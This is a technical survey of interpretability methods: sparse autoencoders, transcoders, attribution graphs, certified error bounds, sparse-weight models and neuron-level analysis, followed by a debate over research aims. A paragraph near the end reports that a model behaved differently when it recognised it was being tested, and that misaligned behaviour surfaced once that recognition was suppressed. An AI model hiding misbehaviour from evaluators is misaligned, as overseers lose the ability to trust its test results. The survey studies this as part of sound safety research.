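$$\mathrm{TC}(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(h)$$

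Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that the feature adds to the output. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the replacement networks that Ladner and Althoff tested on it have 24,576 features each. Training rewards accurate copying and penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active on any input. The function $\phi$ can be, for example, a ReLU or TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Another language model then labels each feature by summarising texts that activate it.

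Transcoders make circuits easier to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a sparse autoencoder feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. Tracing the feature's effect through an MLP means following all of them. A transcoder replaces these neurons with a few active features.

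The triangle of three features in two dimensions, from the discussion of superposition, gives us a tiny sparse autoencoder. If the columns of $W$ are the three directions and the biases are zero, then

$$\mathrm{SAE}(h) = W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h)$$

This copies a single feature exactly. But when the first two features are both present at strength 1, it computes a strength of 0.5 for each, so it turns (0.50, 0.87) into (0.25, 0.43), half the original vector.

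### Attribution graphs and error terms

*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to show how features produce a model's answer to one prompt. The method replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. It then fixes the attention patterns and layer-normalisation scales at the values they had when the original model read the prompt. This makes the input to each feature a plain sum of contributions from earlier features and token embeddings. The features become the nodes of a graph and the contributions become its edges, and the method removes the parts that matter little. Because the graph contains only features active on the prompt, it leaves out many of the interference weights that clutter a full list of connections.

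The transcoders make errors, so the method adds a correction at each layer. For a single-layer transcoder, this is

$$e = \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)$$

With the corrections in place, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt. But $e$ is a vector that makes up the difference, and the graph doesn't show where it comes from.

The tiny autoencoder shows how much this can hide. Its error on (0.50, 0.87) is (0.25, 0.43). Suppose a later feature adds up the two coordinates:

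| Source | Contribution to the later feature |
|---|---|
| First feature | 0.50 |
| Second feature | 0.18 |
| Error term | 0.68 |
| Total | 1.37 |

The total is correct, but half of it is unexplained. The correction also depends on the input, since it would be zero if only the first feature were present. Ladner and Althoff object that patching each input separately partly defeats the purpose of finding the mechanism that the model uses on all inputs. An attribution graph is better seen as a hypothesis about one prompt, which researchers can test by changing features in the real model. The method has spread quickly, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

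Readable features are not good evidence of faithfulness either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-scan study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

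### Bounding the error over a set of inputs

Researchers usually measure a replacement network's error on samples of ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff instead prove a limit that holds for every vector in a set $\mathcal{H}$. A replacement network is δ-equivalent to the model on $\mathcal{H}$ if, for every $h$ in the set,

$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \qquad \text{or, for a transcoder,} \qquad \|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

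The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error in any single coordinate. A smaller $\delta$ therefore means a more faithful copy.

To build a set, they took a sentence from Wikipedia, picked a word with many meanings, and paraphrased the text before it. They recorded the residual-stream vector at that word for every paraphrase and used the smallest box containing all these vectors. The box contains infinitely many points, so sampling cannot check them all. Reachability analysis instead calculates a region guaranteed to contain every possible error.

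We can do this for the tiny autoencoder. Let the first coordinate of $h$ range from 0.5 to 1.5, and the second, $y$, from −0.5 to 0.5. The first feature is then always active, so the ReLU doesn't change it. The second feature's input $z$ ranges from −1.18 to 0.18, so the feature may be on or off. The verifier encloses its ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$0.13z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; 0.13z + 0.16$$

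The third feature has the same range, so the same lines work for it. Passing these limits through the decoder gives an error of at most $0.80|y| + 0.14$ in the second coordinate, which is never above 0.54. The error in the first coordinate is smaller, so the autoencoder is δ-equivalent for $\delta$ = 0.54. Using only the range of each feature, and ignoring how the features depend on $y$, would have given a bound of 0.66.

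An adversarial attack searches the box for the largest error it can find, which gives a lower bound on $\delta$. The error at the point (1, 0.5) is 0.5, so the smallest valid $\delta$ lies between 0.5 and 0.54.

Ladner and Althoff do the same for real replacement networks. These have only one non-linear layer, so the verifier can merge the encoder, the slopes of the lines and the decoder into one matrix, without ever representing a set of vectors in 24,576 dimensions. Checking one sentence at one layer typically took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

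### Results for five model families

Ladner and Althoff first measured how much the 20 strongest features change within a box. They used the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 20 that share 14 features have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, and a major one rewrites the sentence. These are the averages over all layers:

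| Model | Autoencoder, minor | Autoencoder, major | Transcoder, minor | Transcoder, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

The drops in overlap that the paper emphasises, 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones, come only from the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoders, which were the most fragile in the study. The attack also searched the whole box, so the worst point it found may not match any real sentence. Actual paraphrases may therefore change the features less than the table suggests.

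A change in the strongest features between paraphrases doesn't prove that a replacement network is unfaithful, because the model's own computation may have changed too. The underlying model's next-token prediction changed on 21% of minor paraphrases. Conversely, a useless replacement network would have perfect overlap if its strongest features were always the same. The bound on $\delta$ avoids both problems because it compares the replacement network and the model on the same vector.

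For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the certified error was below 1, which is about as large as the differences that the perturbations cause in the residual stream. The error grew in later layers, so much that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features can still be interpreted meaningfully. The errors found by attacks rose too, so the trend is not just a result of loose proofs. Transcoders generally had larger errors, which makes sense because they have to imitate a computation instead of reproducing their input.

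The other model families showed the same trend with depth, but their bounds were less precise. For Llama 3.2 1B's autoencoder at layer 1, the typical smallest $\delta$ was between 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases, and between 0.19 and 1.94 for major ones. This autoencoder keeps only 32 of its 131,072 features on any input. Over the boxes for major paraphrases, the verifier could not determine, for nearly every feature, whether it would be among those 32.

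### Retraining the copy

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the whole error region. This lowered the certified bound by about 90%. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, so the improvement did not come from using more features.

The new bound is still loose, with a median of about 50 even though the boxes typically had a radius of only 0.69. Retraining also seems to make the copy worse near ordinary inputs. It raised the median bound from 11 to 30 in boxes with a radius of 0.01, although it lowered the bound from 320 to 95 in boxes with a radius of 0.1.

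The same calculations can prove that a feature stays among the 20 strongest, which is certain if fewer than 20 other features could reach its lowest possible value. In the tiny autoencoder, the first feature is always at least 0.5 and no other can exceed 0.18, so it provably remains the strongest. Even after retraining, only two or three of GPT-2's top 20 features passed this test. The others may also stay in the top 20, but this is unproven. The result is harder to interpret because the retrained network usually has fewer than 20 active features, so its top 20 must often include inactive ones.

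The proofs also treat each layer separately. The box at each layer comes from recorded activations, not from tracking every possible input through the earlier layers. A proof for the whole model would have to show that every output of one block lies inside the next block's box. At GPT-2's layer 6, the boxes are about five times too small for this. Larger boxes would loosen the bounds, and tracking sets through attention layers loosens them further, much as worst-case noise did in the compact proofs.

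Even a small $\delta$ for the whole model would not show that the replacement network explains it. A network that passes the residual stream through unchanged has $\delta = 0$ but explains nothing. Similarly, a transcoder can match an MLP's output without following its internal steps. The bound only limits how far the replacement can differ from the original, so separate evidence is needed to establish what its features mean.

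### Training models with sparse weights

Another option is to train a model that is easier to interpret in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to be zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares the resulting circuits with the earlier circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2. That circuit has over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in total, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their circuits also pass a slightly stricter test, in which researchers replace each activation outside the circuit with its average over all the training text instead of over one task.

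These circuits are the easiest parts of the sparse models to understand. Gao says that randomly chosen neurons are much less interpretable, and that the test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing. The method also explains newly trained models, not those already in use. Gao hopes to connect a sparse model to part of an existing one, but does not expect the present approach to scale to the most capable models.

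### Returning to neurons

Reading neurons directly needs neither a copy nor a new model. If $a_i(h)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its column of the MLP's output matrix, then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\,v_i + b$$

where $b$ is the output bias. This is exact, so there is no error term. The old objection is that there are too many neurons and that each one means too many things.

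Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the first part in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through them.

Cammarata challenges the second part by counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated jobs developed from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". The percentages depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the theory as a working hypothesis.

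Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested such claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in these groups to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that simulation could at best have repaired. This is better evidence than a readable label because it tests the description's effect inside the network.

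Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, not only at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is an unrelated question about who wrote one of the Gospels. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts. A neuron could still do different things in different contexts, so this finding does not confirm Cammarata's estimate.

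Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. The neurons also detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The strongest objection so far concerns the number of neurons a model needs for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this number in 23 open models, allowing the loss to rise by at most 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a group of neurons that is active for every token. Including that group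 in the count raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

These counts show that even if researchers understood every neuron, the explanation of each prediction would still be very long unless they could group the neurons or limit the question to one behaviour. The counts do not show that individual neurons are hard to understand.

### The dispute over aims

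How much these shortcomings matter depends on what the explanations are for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

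Sparse autoencoders are the team's main example of what went wrong. The team spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reduce the copying error at a given level of sparsity. They could not tell what a lower but non-zero error meant for any practical use, and the error showed no sign of disappearing. The same question applies to a certified $\delta$. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, which mostly proved false, but the features did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for.

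Nanda, Engels and colleagues prefer methods like the one Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The case shows that partial understanding can be useful, but subtracting a direction can have side effects, which Nanda and colleagues say are hard to rule out.

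Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, replied that such fixes may fail without warning if nobody knows why they work. Gao compared full understanding to using a debugger instead of adding print statements. A debugger can reveal wrong assumptions that a programmer would not have thought to test. Understanding is also more likely to carry over to future models that differ from today's.

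Gao thinks the field can measure progress towards this goal. One test replaces a feature's activations with those predicted from its explanation, and another applies causal scrubbing to a circuit. Neither should reduce performance. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers can devise, so weaker ones are needed for now. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of progress to measure, though it also shows how far away the goal is.

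One commenter on Gao's post called full understanding unattainable. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. Heuristic arguments could require less, but even these are difficult in practice because some components compensate when researchers remove others. The commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue because its results may last longer.

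*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a reply to both posts, proposes training AI assistants to interpret models. In its example, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder has to answer questions about the model's behaviour using only this list. More data and computing power should improve the assistant, and people can check many of its answers. But a correct answer about behaviour does not identify the steps that produced the behaviour, so this approach can succeed without providing a mechanistic explanation.

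Anthropic's interpretability team has since become more pragmatic too. It used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may no longer reveal problems. This makes work on model internals more urgent, but it does not settle whether full reverse engineering is possible.
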